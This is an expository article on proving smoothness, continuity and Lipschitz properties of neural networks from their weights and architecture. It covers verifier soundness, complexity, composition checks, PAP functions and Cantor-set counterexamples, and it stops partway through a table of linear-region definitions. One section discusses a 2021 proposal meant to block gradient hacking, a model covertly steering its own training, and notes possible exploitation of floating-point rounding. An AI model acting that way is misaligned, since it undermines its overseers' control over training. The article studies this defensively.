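# Verifying mathematical properties of a neural network from its weights

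## What does it mean to verify a function stored as weights?

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove that a neural network has a stated property, such as never giving an output above a certain limit. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say) and returns another list (a score for "cat", a score for "dog"). Engineers choose its architecture, a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations, but leave the constants unspecified. A training procedure then sets the constants and adjusts them in many small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. These constants are the network's weights. Here "weights" includes the constants that are added rather than multiplied by, which some authors call biases. After training, the weights stay fixed and are stored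 in a file as arrays of numbers.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces proofs about programs to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right answer. He proved a small lemma for each instruction and then combined the lemmas. A proof of that kind needs a mathematical definition of the right answer, and there is none for "this picture shows a cat". Researchers therefore settle for narrower properties that they can state exactly. Some concern behaviour, such as whether a slight change in brightness changes the label. Others concern the shape of the function, such as whether it is continuous, whether it has a slope at every point and how steep it gets. A student can settle these for x² + sin x by looking at the formula, but it is less obvious how to determine them from an array of a billion numbers.

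### From stored numbers to a formula

One very small network is enough to show how the numbers bear on the question:

N(x) = ReLU(x) + c·ReLU(−x)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x): it returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The architecture behind N has one input, two inner nodes and one output. Each inner node multiplies x by a weight, adds another weight and applies ReLU; the output node takes a weighted sum. With its blanks showing, the recipe is

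v₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + v₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + d

and N is what results from w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, v₁ = 1, v₂ = c and zeros for the rest. On disk, N is the list 1, −1, 0, 0, 1, c, 0.

For positive x, the second term of N is zero, so N(x) = x, a line of slope 1. For negative x, the first term is zero, so N(x) = −cx, a line of slope −c. The two lines meet at 0 for every c, but their slopes agree only if c = −1, in which case N(x) = x everywhere. For any other c, N has a corner at 0, where the slope jumps by 1 + c. Whether N is smooth therefore depends on c, one of its seven stored numbers.

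The same translation works for large networks. Albarghouthi introduces a variable for the output of every node and writes one logical condition per node, plus conditions that connect each node to the next. For N, with h₁ and h₂ as the outputs of the inner nodes, the conditions amount to this:

- if x > 0 then h₁ = x, and if x ≤ 0 then h₁ = 0;
- if −x > 0 then h₂ = −x, and if −x ≤ 0 then h₂ = 0;
- N(x) = h₁ + c·h₂.

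A network's weights and architecture together are already a formula: a set of conditions satisfied by exactly the values that occur when the network runs. The formula's length grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and connections. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) starts from this fact to classify how hard various questions about networks are. Unlike textbook formulas, a network's formula is enormously long, and nobody can tell what its constants are for by reading them.

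### Words for the shape of a function

A function f is continuous at a point a if, for any tolerance, however small, all inputs close enough to a give outputs within that tolerance of f(a). The function x² is continuous everywhere. The step function, which is 0 for negative x and 1 from zero onwards, is not continuous at 0. Differentiability is a stronger condition than continuity. The function f is differentiable at a if the ratio (f(a + h) − f(a))/h approaches the same number as h shrinks towards zero from either side. That number is the derivative, or slope, of f at a. For x² at a = 3, it is 6. A kink is a point where a function is continuous but has no derivative. The absolute value |x| has one at 0, where the ratio is 1 for every positive h and −1 for every negative h. A smooth function, such as x², has derivatives of every order at every point.

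ReLU networks are rarely smooth, so some weaker terms are useful. A function is piecewise smooth if its domain splits into countably many pieces (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and it agrees with a smooth function on each piece. The step function is piecewise smooth with two pieces, so a piecewise-smooth function need not be continuous. A piecewise-linear function is continuous and has finitely many pieces, and on each piece it is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. For example, |x| is piecewise linear, with the pieces −x and x. Albarghouthi's definition of "piecewise linear" doesn't require continuity, so it also includes the step function.

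A set has measure zero if a random input from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in it. A single point on the number line has measure zero, and so does a straight line in the plane, although it contains infinitely many points. "Almost everywhere" means "everywhere outside a set of measure zero", so ReLU is differentiable almost everywhere because it has only one kink.

The Lipschitz constant measures how steep a function f can get. It is the smallest number that the ratio of change in output to change in input, |f(x) − f(y)| / |x − y|, never exceeds for any two distinct points in a stated domain. For x² between 0 and 1, it is 2. On the whole number line, x² has no finite Lipschitz constant because it gets steeper without limit. For N on the whole line, it is 1 or |c|, whichever is larger.

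| c | Slope of N left of 0 | Slope right of 0 | Kink at 0 | Lipschitz constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | no | 1 |
| −0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | yes | 3 |

A bound on steepness is thus no evidence about kinks, because four of the five networks in the table have the same Lipschitz constant and only one of those four is smooth. The table also shows that smoothness can fail abruptly, since changing c by 0.01, or even by a billionth, destroys it.

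### Properties and verifiers

In verification, a property is a claim about every input in a stated domain. Albarghouthi writes it as a precondition, which specifies the inputs, and a postcondition on the outputs. For example, the property "For every x between −1 and 1, N(x) is at most 2" is true exactly when c is at most 2, because the largest value of N on that interval is the larger of 1 and c. If c = 3, the input x = −1 is a counterexample, because it gives the output 3. Some properties compare several inputs, such as monotonicity, which means that a larger input never gives a smaller output. N is monotone exactly when c ≤ 0. Testing a network on many inputs may find a counterexample, but passing a million tests doesn't prove the property, because infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1 remain untested.

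A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property for the whole domain. It can return "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete.

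A sound verifier can be incomplete, meaning that it fails to prove some true properties. For example, when c = 1, N(x) = |x|, so N(x) is at most 1 between −1 and 1. On that interval, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each at most 1. A verifier that bounds each term separately and adds the bounds can prove only that N(x) is at most 2, so it must return "unknown" for the tighter bound of 1. Its bound is too loose because it doesn't account for the fact that the two terms are never positive at the same time.

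### Why completeness costs time

Complete verifiers must in effect keep track of which ReLUs can be positive together, and the number of combinations can double with each additional ReLU. Complexity theory describes how serious this is by sorting problems according to how the number of computing steps grows with the size of the problem. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the size, such as n² or n³. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* presents this as the accepted standard for what is feasible. NP is the class of problems where a proposed solution is quick to check in the same sense, whether or not it is quick to find. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives the example of a university with 400 applicants for 100 dormitory places and a list of pairs who must not both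 get in. It is easy to check a proposed list of 100 against the forbidden pairs, but there are more possible lists than atoms in the known universe, and nobody knows a method that reliably avoids something like a search through them.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and the usual conjecture is that none exists. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (late November 2026) still treats the question as open after a run of AI-assisted proofs of other famous problems.

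Verification has the same asymmetry. Checking a proposed counterexample takes one run of the network, but finding one may take a long search. For ReLU networks, Wurm classifies the problem of deciding whether outputs stay within given limits for every input as co-NP-complete. Such a problem is one of the hardest problems in NP with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped, so "no" is the answer that has a quick check. A fast general method for either problem would give one for the other. These results describe the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Similarly, Albarghouthi notes that deciding whether one of the logical formulas above has a solution is NP-complete (in NP and also NP-hard), yet existing solvers can handle large formulas.

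### What the examiner has to work with

Verification tools assume that the examiner has both the weights and the architecture, which together give the whole formula. A file in ONNX, a common format for trained networks, holds the weights and the list of operations. A separate file in the VNN-LIB language specifies the property as linear constraints on inputs and outputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the two formats as the infrastructure of the field's annual competition. For N, the examiner reads c from the ONNX file and compares it with −1.

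Often an outsider can only query a network by sending inputs and seeing outputs. What queries can establish depends on what the outsider already knows. Someone who knows the architecture of N and every weight except c can find c with one query, since N(−1) = c. If the outsider knows nothing about the function, no finite number of queries can determine whether it is smooth, because both a smooth curve and a zigzag can pass through any finite set of points. Nor can any finite number prove an upper limit on the output, although a single query can refute one. Knowing the weights helps because they provide information about the function at inputs nobody has tried.

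The program that runs on a machine also differs from the mathematical function, because computers keep a limited number of digits and round as they go. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish the theoretical network, which uses real numbers, from the deployed network, which depends on the precision, the hardware and the order of operations. A proof about the theoretical network may not hold for the deployed one.

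### Smooth in what?

Training reverses the setup above, where c was fixed and x varied. The standard method, gradient descent, keeps the examples fixed, computes how the network's error would change with each weight, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This rate of change is a derivative with respect to the weight, so, as Albarghouthi notes, efficient training calls for operations that are differentiable, or at least differentiable almost everywhere. Gradient descent depends on smoothness in the weights, which a network can have without being smooth in its inputs.

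N, for example, is smooth in c but usually not in x. When x is fixed at −2, N equals 2c, which is a straight line in c. When x is fixed at 3, N equals 3 for every c, so the slope in c is zero and this example adds nothing to the training gradient for c. As a function of x, N has a kink for every c except −1. The reverse can also happen. The one-node network ReLU(wx + b) with w = 0 and b = 0 returns 0 for every x, so it is smooth in x. But if b varies while w stays at 0, the output is ReLU(b), which has a kink at the stored value b = 0.

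How hard a question is also depends on which quantities are unknown. When c is known, the term c·h₂ in the formula for N is a constant times an unknown, and every condition is linear. If c is also unknown, the term is a product of two unknowns and is no longer linear. Wurm proves that this matters even for networks whose nodes apply no ReLU or other nonlinear function. For those networks, the questions about inputs that earlier researchers had studied are all in P, but asking whether some choice of weights within a given range leads to a given behaviour is NP-hard, and probably harder than anything in NP.

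### A question from 2021

The comments on Leo Gao's *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021), a LessWrong post, discuss how to check smoothness in a trained network. Gao wanted a condition that would rule out one way a model might influence its own training, and tentatively proposed that the function be continuous everywhere and differentiable except on a countable set of points. Requiring differentiability everywhere would have excluded ReLU, while requiring only continuity would have allowed functions such as the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. A reader asked how anyone could verify such a property when the function is stored numerically in weights rather than symbolically. Gao suggested checking the architecture instead of the weights, since all ReLU networks would meet the condition, and so, Gao thought, would any network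 whose components each meet it. Gao added that a network might still exploit floating-point rounding, but treated that as a distinct kind of failure.

Whether the answer is right in general depends on which properties are preserved when components are combined. It is right for N because each ReLU has one kink, the sum is continuous, and N has at most one point without a derivative for every possible c, so we can verify this without opening the file. Showing that N has no kink at all requires reading c from the file.

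## When does the check that works for a formula also work for a network?

Anyone who has taken calculus can see that x² + sin x is smooth, and the reasoning behind this is a short proof. Both x² and sin x are smooth, and the sum of two smooth functions is smooth. Longer formulas yield to the same procedure. Give every basic operation a label, such as "continuous" or "smooth". Then work outwards from the input, labelling each larger expression by a rule that depends only on the labels of its parts. The rules are theorems of calculus:

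- Sums and products of continuous functions are continuous, and sums and products of smooth functions are smooth.
- The same goes for compositions, in which one function takes another's output as its input.
- A quotient of smooth functions is smooth if the denominator is never zero.

This is the composition check. It handles each operation once, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

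A network is a formula too, but writing it on one line is impractical. Many nodes can use the same earlier value, and a one-line formula would repeat that value's whole expression at every use, so its length could multiply with each layer. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) avoids this by describing a program as a numbered list of values, each computed from earlier ones. The check then needs one label per value. For N(x) = ReLU(x) + c·ReLU(−x), the list is x, −x, ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), c·ReLU(−x), N(x). Every operation in the list is continuous, so N is continuous, and the check never uses the value of c. The time the check takes grows only in proportion to the network's size, even for a network with a billion weights.

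### Where the check falls short

The composition check is sound but incomplete. For example, the function x·|x| equals x² for positive x and −x² for negative x. At 0, the ratio in the definition of the derivative is h·|h|/h = |h|, which goes to 0 as h does, so the function is differentiable everywhere. But |x| has a kink at 0, and the product rule applies only if both factors are differentiable, so the check has to return "unknown". The same happens with N when c = −1. N(x) is then equal to x, but the check finds two ReLUs and has no rule for cancelling their kinks.

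Computing the slope at 0 doesn't reveal the cancellation either. Training software computes slopes by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to one operation at a time, so two programs for the same function can give different slopes. TensorFlow takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0. With c = −1, this convention gives N a slope of 0 at 0, although the slope of x is 1. Bolte and Pauwels ran a similar experiment with ReLU(−t) + t, which equals ReLU(t) for every t. TensorFlow returned a slope of 1 at t = 0 for the longer expression and 0 for the shorter one.

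A cleverer check could handle x·|x|, but for a rich enough class of formulas no check can always return the right answer. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every formula in a certain class, whether it equals zero everywhere. The class consists of the formulas built from a variable x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, composition and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. Such a problem is called undecidable, which is worse than NP-hard because even an algorithm with unlimited time cannot solve it.

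Richardson's theorem implies that smoothness is undecidable too. Any formula A(x) in the class can be multiplied by |y|, where y is a second variable. The product A(x)·|y| is differentiable everywhere if A is zero everywhere, but otherwise it has a kink at y = 0 for any x where A(x) is not zero. An algorithm that decided differentiability would therefore also decide whether A is zero everywhere, which the theorem rules out.

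The theorem depends on the sine function. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons and logical words such as "for every". ReLU networks with rational weights can be described in these terms, so the algorithm can decide exact questions about their smoothness, though it may need a great deal of computation. Some networks also use the exponential function. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that an algorithm also exists for statements with exponentials if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved claim in number theory, is true.

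### A check for real programs

*Smoothness Analysis for Probabilistic Programs with Application to Optimised Variational Inference* (Lee, Rival and Yang, 2022) presents a composition check for Pyro, a programming language for statistical models, some of which contain neural networks. Pyro fits a model by following estimates of a gradient, and its preferred estimator is correct on average only if the model is smooth enough. The paper's smallest example is a 16-line program whose probability density jumps when one variable crosses zero. Pyro's default method does not account for the jump and converges to the parameter values (0, 0), but the best values are about (0.95, 1.52).

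Lee and colleagues point out that no finite set of runs can even refute differentiability, because the definition involves a limit, so they analyze the program's code without running it. For each variable, the analysis keeps one set of inputs in which the variable is certainly smooth and another on which it may depend. An "if" command removes every input in its condition from the smooth sets. Suppose a program sets y to x·x and then sets s to 1 if x ≥ 0 and to −1 otherwise. Only s jumps at x = 0, but the analysis stops treating either variable as smooth in x. It loses the fact that y is smooth, but it never treats a variable as smooth when it isn't.

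The quotient x/y is smooth in y if y always lies between 1 and 10, but not in general. A preliminary pass therefore computes a range for every number in the program, and the main pass uses these ranges to check which operations are smooth over them.

The same analysis works for many properties besides differentiability. Lee and colleagues prove that it is sound for any property that meets five assumptions, provided that its labels for single expressions are correct:

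- Projection: a function that returns some of its inputs and drops the rest has the property.
- Pairing: if two functions of the same inputs have the property, so does the function that returns both outputs together.
- Restriction: a function with the property keeps it when some of its inputs are held fixed.
- Composition: if two functions have the property, so does the function that applies one after the other.
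- Strictness: the function that is undefined everywhere has the property. The proof needs this for loops, which may never finish.

Continuity, differentiability, smoothness and having a finite Lipschitz constant all meet the five assumptions. Differentiability almost everywhere fails two of them, restriction and composition. Restriction fails, for example, when F(x₁, x₂) is 0 for all x₁ ≠ 0 and F(0, x₂) is a function of x₂ with no derivative anywhere. F is differentiable almost everywhere, because the line x₁ = 0 has measure zero, but fixing x₁ at 0 leaves a function of x₂ that is differentiable nowhere.

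Such failures have caused errors in print. Swarat Chaudhuri, Sumit Gulwani and Roberto Lublinerman published analyses in 2010 and 2012 that were meant to prove programs continuous, and Lee and colleagues found both to be unsound. One of their counterexamples is the function

h(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂/(x₁² + x₂²), with h(0, 0) = 0.

The function h is continuous in each input when the other is held fixed. But along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, h equals 1/2 everywhere except at the origin, where it is 0. The 2010 analysis had a rule that inferred joint continuity from continuity in each input separately, and h is a counterexample to that rule. The 2012 analysis used only separate continuity but assumed that composition preserves it. This assumption is also false, because h(x, x) jumps at x = 0.

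Both analyses also mishandled dependencies. Suppose a program sets y to 0 if x < 0 and to 1 otherwise, and then sets z to x + y. Then z jumps by 1 at x = 0, because y does. The published rule for sequences nevertheless classified z as continuous in x, because the first command leaves x unchanged and z is continuous in x in the second command.

Loops caused a further error. One example program runs a loop while x is strictly between 0 and 1. If x is at most 1/2, the loop adds x to y and then doubles x. Otherwise, it adds 1 − x to y and sets x to 1. Each pass is continuous. For any starting value x strictly between 0 and 1, the additions total 1 − x, which approaches 1 as x approaches 0. If x starts at 0, the loop never runs and adds nothing, so the final value of y jumps there. Lee and colleagues present these errors as evidence that such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice, but don't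 claim that they are hard to repair.

Lee and colleagues tested their analysis on 13 example programs from Pyro's website and on the 16-line program above. In all 14, a check by hand confirmed that it had found exactly the variables and parameters in which the density is smooth. The programs reported in the paper's main text have 16 to 205 lines, and each analysis took about a tenth of a second or less. The model in one program, which labels biological cells, has 12 continuous variables and parameters. The density is locally Lipschitz in all 12, meaning that it has a finite Lipschitz constant in some neighbourhood of every point, but ReLU and similar functions make it non-differentiable in 6 of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that local Lipschitz continuity is the better requirement for Pyro's estimator, since differentiability excludes too many working models. Pyro's default choice violated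 even this weaker requirement in the 16-line program and in an image model that divides by a random variable.

These are small programs, but the result suggests that incompleteness matters little in ordinary code. However, the analysis relies on the researchers' own labels for library functions, and one wrong label would make it unsound.

### Testing the claim from 2021

Gao's 2021 suggestion amounts to running this check with the label "continuous everywhere and differentiable except on a countable set". This relies on the assumptions that all ReLU networks qualify for the label and that any network qualifies if its components do.

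Gao was right about ReLU for networks with one input, because such a network has finitely many kinks. With two inputs, ReLU(x₁) is a counterexample. It has a kink at (0, x₂) for every x₂, so it has uncountably many kinks. No ReLU network with two or more inputs meets the condition unless it is affine and so has no kinks, because a countable set of points cannot separate two linear regions with different slopes.

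The example also refutes the claim about components. The map from (x₁, x₂) to x₁ is smooth, and ReLU has one kink, so both meet the condition, but their composition doesn't.

The claim about composition fails even with only one input, and the counterexample uses the Cantor set. To build this set, we start with the interval from 0 to 1 and remove its middle third, keeping the endpoints of that third. We then remove the middle third of each remaining interval in the same way, and repeat forever. After k steps, 2ᵏ intervals remain, each of length 3⁻ᵏ, so their total length is (2/3)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero. The points that survive every step form the Cantor set. It has measure zero, but it is uncountable, because every infinite sequence of choices between "left" and "right" leads to a different point.

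Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point of the Cantor set, and define

f(x) = d(x)² and g(y) = √|y|.

Both functions are continuous. The function g is differentiable except at 0, where it becomes infinitely steep. The function f has a kink at the midpoint of every gap, where the nearest point of the Cantor set switches from one end of the gap to the other. There are countably many gaps, so f has countably many kinks. At a point p of the Cantor set, f(p) = 0. The distance from p + h to the set is at most |h|, so f(p + h) is at most h², and f has slope 0 at p. Everywhere else f is smooth. Both f and g therefore meet Gao's condition.

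Their composition g(f(x)) is d(x), the plain distance to the Cantor set. Take any point p of the set. Other points of the set lie arbitrarily close to p, and d is zero at all of them, so if d has a derivative at p, it must be 0. But p also lies in one of the intervals of length 3⁻ᵏ that remain after k steps. The next step removes the middle third of that interval. The midpoint of that third is at most 3⁻ᵏ/2 from p and exactly 3⁻ᵏ/6 from the Cantor set. Between p and that midpoint, d therefore changes by at least 1/3 as much as x. This holds for every k, and the midpoints approach p as k grows, so the derivative at p can't be 0. Hence d has no derivative at any point of the Cantor set, and the exceptions are uncountable.

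The function g has only one bad point, but f maps uncountably many inputs to it. No finite ReLU network computes f, so this is not a counterexample for ReLU networks with one input. However, it does show that Gao's condition is the wrong label for a general check.

### Why "almost everywhere" also fails

The Cantor set has measure zero, so d is still differentiable almost everywhere. Replacing "except on a countable set" with "except on a set of measure zero" would therefore admit d, as well as ReLU(x₁), but composing functions can break the weaker condition. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives two continuous functions that are differentiable almost everywhere but whose composition has no derivative on a set of measure 1/2. Programmers often justify automatic differentiation by arguing that kinks are too rare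 to matter, and this example shows that the argument fails.

The example begins with a "fat" Cantor set. Step k removes a gap of length ½·3⁻ᵏ, half the usual width, from the middle of each remaining interval. The gaps add up to 1/2, so the remaining set has measure 1/2, but it contains no interval. The inner function f is continuous and increasing. It stretches every gap to twice its width and squeezes everything else, so it maps the fat Cantor set onto the ordinary one. The outer function g is 0 on the ordinary Cantor set and forms an arch of height 2⁻ᵏ over each gap from step k. The gaps' widths shrink faster than the arches' heights, so the arches get steeper as k grows.

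The composition g(f(x)) is 0 on the fat Cantor set and has an arch over every gap. At a point p of the set, any derivative would again have to be 0, because other points of the set lie arbitrarily close. But for every large k, an arch of height 2⁻ᵏ has its peak less than 2⁻ᵏ away from p, so the change in the composition divided by the distance from p exceeds 1 there. The composition therefore has no derivative at p. An input chosen at random between 0 and 1 has probability 1/2 of being such a point, whereas the probability of choosing a point without a derivative was zero for f and for g.

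A much simpler example from the same paper shows that the ordinary chain rule can fail for every input. Let f(x) = 1/2 for all x and g(y) = ReLU(y − 1/2) + 1/2. The composition is constant, so its slope is 0, but the chain rule requires the slope of g at 1/2, where g has a kink and therefore no slope. The same thing can happen in a network if an earlier layer has a constant output, so inputs at a kink are not always rare.

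One response is to treat ReLU as undefined at 0. Lucatelli Nunes and Vákár (2022), in *Automatic Differentiation for ML-family languages*, do this to prove automatic differentiation correct for a large class of programs, and justify it by noting that real numbers are only a rough model of computer arithmetic. Composition then causes no trouble, because every function is differentiable wherever it is defined. However, N has no value at 0 for any c, even c = −1, and ReLU of a constant 0 has no value for any input. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know what the network does at its kinks.

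### A label that survives composition

Lee and colleagues solved the problem with a stronger label, whose definition relies on analytic functions. A function is analytic if it has derivatives of every order and, near each point, equals its Taylor series, the infinite polynomial determined by its derivatives at that point. Examples include polynomials, sine and the exponential function. On a connected domain, an analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of measure zero.

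A function is piecewise analytic under analytic partition, or PAP, if two things hold:

- Its domain splits into countably many pieces, each consisting of the points that satisfy finitely many conditions of the form a(x) > 0 or b(x) ≤ 0, where a and b are analytic.
- On each piece, it agrees with a function that is analytic on an open set containing the piece.

ReLU is PAP with two pieces, since it agrees with x where x > 0 and with 0 where x ≤ 0. The function √|x| is PAP with three pieces: the positive numbers, the negative numbers and the point 0. The conditions x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0 together define the last piece, where the function agrees with the constant 0.

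Every PAP function is differentiable almost everywhere. Kinks and jumps can occur only where a border function is zero, and each border function that matters is zero only on a set of measure zero. There are countably many border functions, so the union of these sets also has measure zero. A function that is only piecewise analytic may not be differentiable almost everywhere, because without a condition on the borders a piece could be a fat Cantor set.

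A composition of two PAP functions is also PAP. If f has pieces Aᵢ with analytic functions fᵢ, and g has pieces Bⱼ with analytic functions gⱼ, we can divide each Aᵢ into smaller pieces according to which Bⱼ contains fᵢ(x). On each smaller piece, g(f(x)) equals gⱼ(fᵢ(x)), which is analytic because a composition of analytic functions is analytic. The new borders are given by conditions such as a(fᵢ(x)) > 0, where a is analytic, so a(fᵢ(x)) is analytic for the same reason. There is one smaller piece for each pair (i, j), so the pieces are still countable. A similar argument covers "if" commands. Lee and colleagues report that practically every basic function in automatic differentiation software is PAP and that they know of no exception in practical use.

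Requiring functions to be continuous and PAP also repairs Gao's claim. Every ReLU network meets this condition, and composition preserves it. The condition implies that the exceptions to differentiability are countable for functions of one input, as Gao wanted, and have measure zero for functions of several inputs. The squared distance to the Cantor set is not PAP. If it were, its composition with √|y| would also be PAP and could have only countably many exceptions, but it has uncountably many.

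Bolte and Pauwels study a related class, elementary selections, which are continuous functions with finitely many pieces. Each piece is an expression built from arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms, and inequalities between such expressions define the borders. Sums, products and compositions of elementary selections are also elementary selections. In other work, they proved that automatic differentiation returns the true derivative for almost every input if a function is locally Lipschitz and definable. A definable function belongs to a family of sets and functions that is closed under the basic operations of logic, and every subset of the number line in that family consists of finitely many points and intervals. This excludes the Cantor set and the sine function on the whole line, because sine's zeros are infinitely many separate points. PAP allows countably many pieces, so it includes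 sine.

### The common layers

All the modern network operations in the table are PAP, so a network made of them is piecewise smooth whatever its weights are. Only some of the operations are also continuous.

| Operation | What it computes | Continuous? | Differentiable everywhere? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affine layer | weighted sums plus constants | yes | yes |
| ReLU | max(0, x) | yes | no, kink at 0 |
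| GELU | x times the probability that a standard normal variable is below x | yes | yes |
| Softmax | exponentials of the inputs, each divided by their sum | yes | yes |
| Normalisation with ε > 0 | (x − mean)/√(variance + ε) | yes | yes |
| Normalisation with ε = 0 | (x − mean)/√variance | no | no |
| Max-pooling | the largest input in a group | yes | no, kinks at ties |
| Top-k expert routing | a weighted sum of k selected subnetworks | no | no, jumps at ties |
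| Argmax | the position of the largest input | no | no, jumps at ties |
| Rounding | the nearest whole number | no | no, jumps halfway between whole numbers |

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It divides by a sum of exponentials, which is always positive, so we can conclude that it is smooth without knowing the range of the scores.

Normalisation rescales a list of numbers so that their mean is 0 and their spread is about 1. It does this by dividing by the standard deviation, which is zero when all the numbers are equal. For a list of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the first becomes (x₁ − x₂)/|x₁ − x₂|. This is 1 if x₁ is larger and −1 if x₂ is larger, so it jumps when the numbers are equal. Engineers avoid division by zero by adding a small positive constant ε to the variance, which makes the function smooth, though it can still be very steep. If u is half the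 difference between the two numbers, the formula becomes u/√(u² + ε), whose slope at u = 0 is 1/√ε. With ε = 0.00001, a common choice, the slope is about 316.

Max-pooling returns the value of the largest input, while argmax returns its position. When two inputs tie, their values are equal, so the largest value changes continuously as one overtakes the other, but its position changes abruptly. Bolte and Pauwels make the same distinction in their examples, counting the k-th largest value as an elementary selection but using its index only to choose between pieces.

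Top-k routing selects parts of a network by rank, which can make the output discontinuous. In a "mixture of experts", a design common in large language models, a layer contains many subnetworks called experts. A small router scores each expert, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. It then adds up their outputs, weighted by shares that depend on the scores. If a slight change in the input lifts another expert's score above that of the lowest-scoring selected expert, the layer swaps the two. Their scores are equal at the swap, so they receive the same share, and the output jumps by that share times the difference between their outputs. For example, if k = 1, the share is 1 and the two experts output 3 and 1, the jump is 2. The output is continuous only if, at every such tie, the two experts' outputs are equal or their share is zero. Neither condition follows from the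 architecture, so the check has to return "unknown" for continuity.

Networks that store or process numbers in few digits use rounding. Rounding has infinitely many pieces when its input can be any real number, so it is PAP but not definable. Argmax turns a classifier's scores into a label, so the label can be a discontinuous function of the picture even when the scores are smooth functions of it. Some language models also use argmax to choose the next word.

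A network gets the weakest label among its parts. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, combines affine layers, products, softmax, normalisation and a function such as GELU. If the ε in its normalisation is positive and there is no expert routing, it is smooth for every choice of weights. The inputs here are the lists of numbers that represent words, because the words themselves form a finite set, on which continuity places no restriction. Replacing GELU with ReLU weakens the guarantee to "continuous and PAP", and adding top-k routing weakens it to "PAP".

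### What the architecture doesn't guarantee

PAP is a weak property. The step function is PAP, with two constant pieces, and nothing in the definition limits the size of a jump or the number of jumps, as long as they are countable. Adding continuity rules out jumps but still allows functions that behave much like them. For instance, the function

(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − w))/w

is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 as x goes from 0 to w, and stays there. It is continuous for every positive w, but if w is a billionth, few tests would distinguish it from a step.

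Gao's condition excludes the Cantor function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, as intended, but this gains little because the condition still allows close approximations of it. One such approximation rises by 2⁻²⁰ at a constant slope on each of the roughly one million short intervals that remain after 20 steps of constructing the Cantor set, and it is flat on the gaps between them. It is continuous and piecewise linear, and it is never more than a millionth away from the Cantor function. A ReLU network with one layer of about two million nodes can compute it exactly, because each node supplies one change of slope. The network is flat on 99.97% of the interval between 0 and 1 and has a slope of about 3,325 on the rest, so only about three of 10,000 random inputs would fall where the slope is not zero.

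A limit on steepness would exclude this network. If the slope of a continuous piecewise-linear function never exceeds L, the function must slope upwards on intervals of total length at least 1/L to rise by 1. With L = 10, that is at least a tenth of the interval. But the architecture of a ReLU network doesn't impose such a limit, because multiplying the weights of its output node by 1,000 multiplies every slope by 1,000 without changing the labels.

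## Which smoothness questions depend on the weights, and how hard are they?

Whether a ReLU network has a kink depends on its weights. For example, N(x) = ReLU(x) + c·ReLU(−x) has a kink at 0 unless c = −1, so reading c from the file is enough to decide. In a larger network, another ReLU may cancel a kink, or a later one may remove it by outputting zero around it. A fast algorithm can decide whether any kink remains in a network with one layer of ReLUs, but the problem is NP-hard with two layers.

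### A smooth ReLU network is affine

A piecewise-linear function that is differentiable everywhere must be affine. With one input, the function consists of finitely many straight segments. Where two segments meet, the left derivative is the left segment's slope and the right derivative is the right segment's slope. These must be equal because the function is differentiable there. All the segments therefore have the same slope, and because the function is continuous, they form a single line.

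With several inputs, the same argument applies along every straight line through the input space, so a differentiable f is affine along every line. In particular, its value halfway between two inputs is the average of its values at the two. Let g(x) = f(x) − f(0). Along the line through 0 and x, g is affine and equals zero at 0, so g(tx) = t·g(x) for every number t. Together with the halfway rule, this gives

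g(x + y) = 2·g((x + y)/2) = g(x) + g(y).

So g is linear, and f is a linear map plus a constant.

A ReLU network is therefore smooth only if it computes an affine function, so checking whether it is smooth means checking whether it has only one linear region.

The halfway rule can also quickly refute smoothness. If the output at the midpoint of two inputs isn't the average of the outputs at the ends, the network has a kink somewhere between them. For N with c = 1, the inputs −1 and 1 both give 1, but their midpoint gives 0. Passing this test for one pair of inputs doesn't show that the network is smooth at other inputs.

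### Six definitions of a linear region

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of a linear region in the literature, which can give different counts for the same network. In the table, "full-dimensional" excludes lower-dimensional sets, such as a point on a line or a line in the plane.

| Name | What counts as one region | N with c = −1 | N with c = 1 |
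| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation region | all inputs for which the same ReLUs are positive | 3 | 3 |
| Proper activation region | a full-dimensional activation region | 2 | 2 |
| Convex region | one piece when the fewest possible convex pieces, fitted face to face, cover the input space | 1 | 2 |
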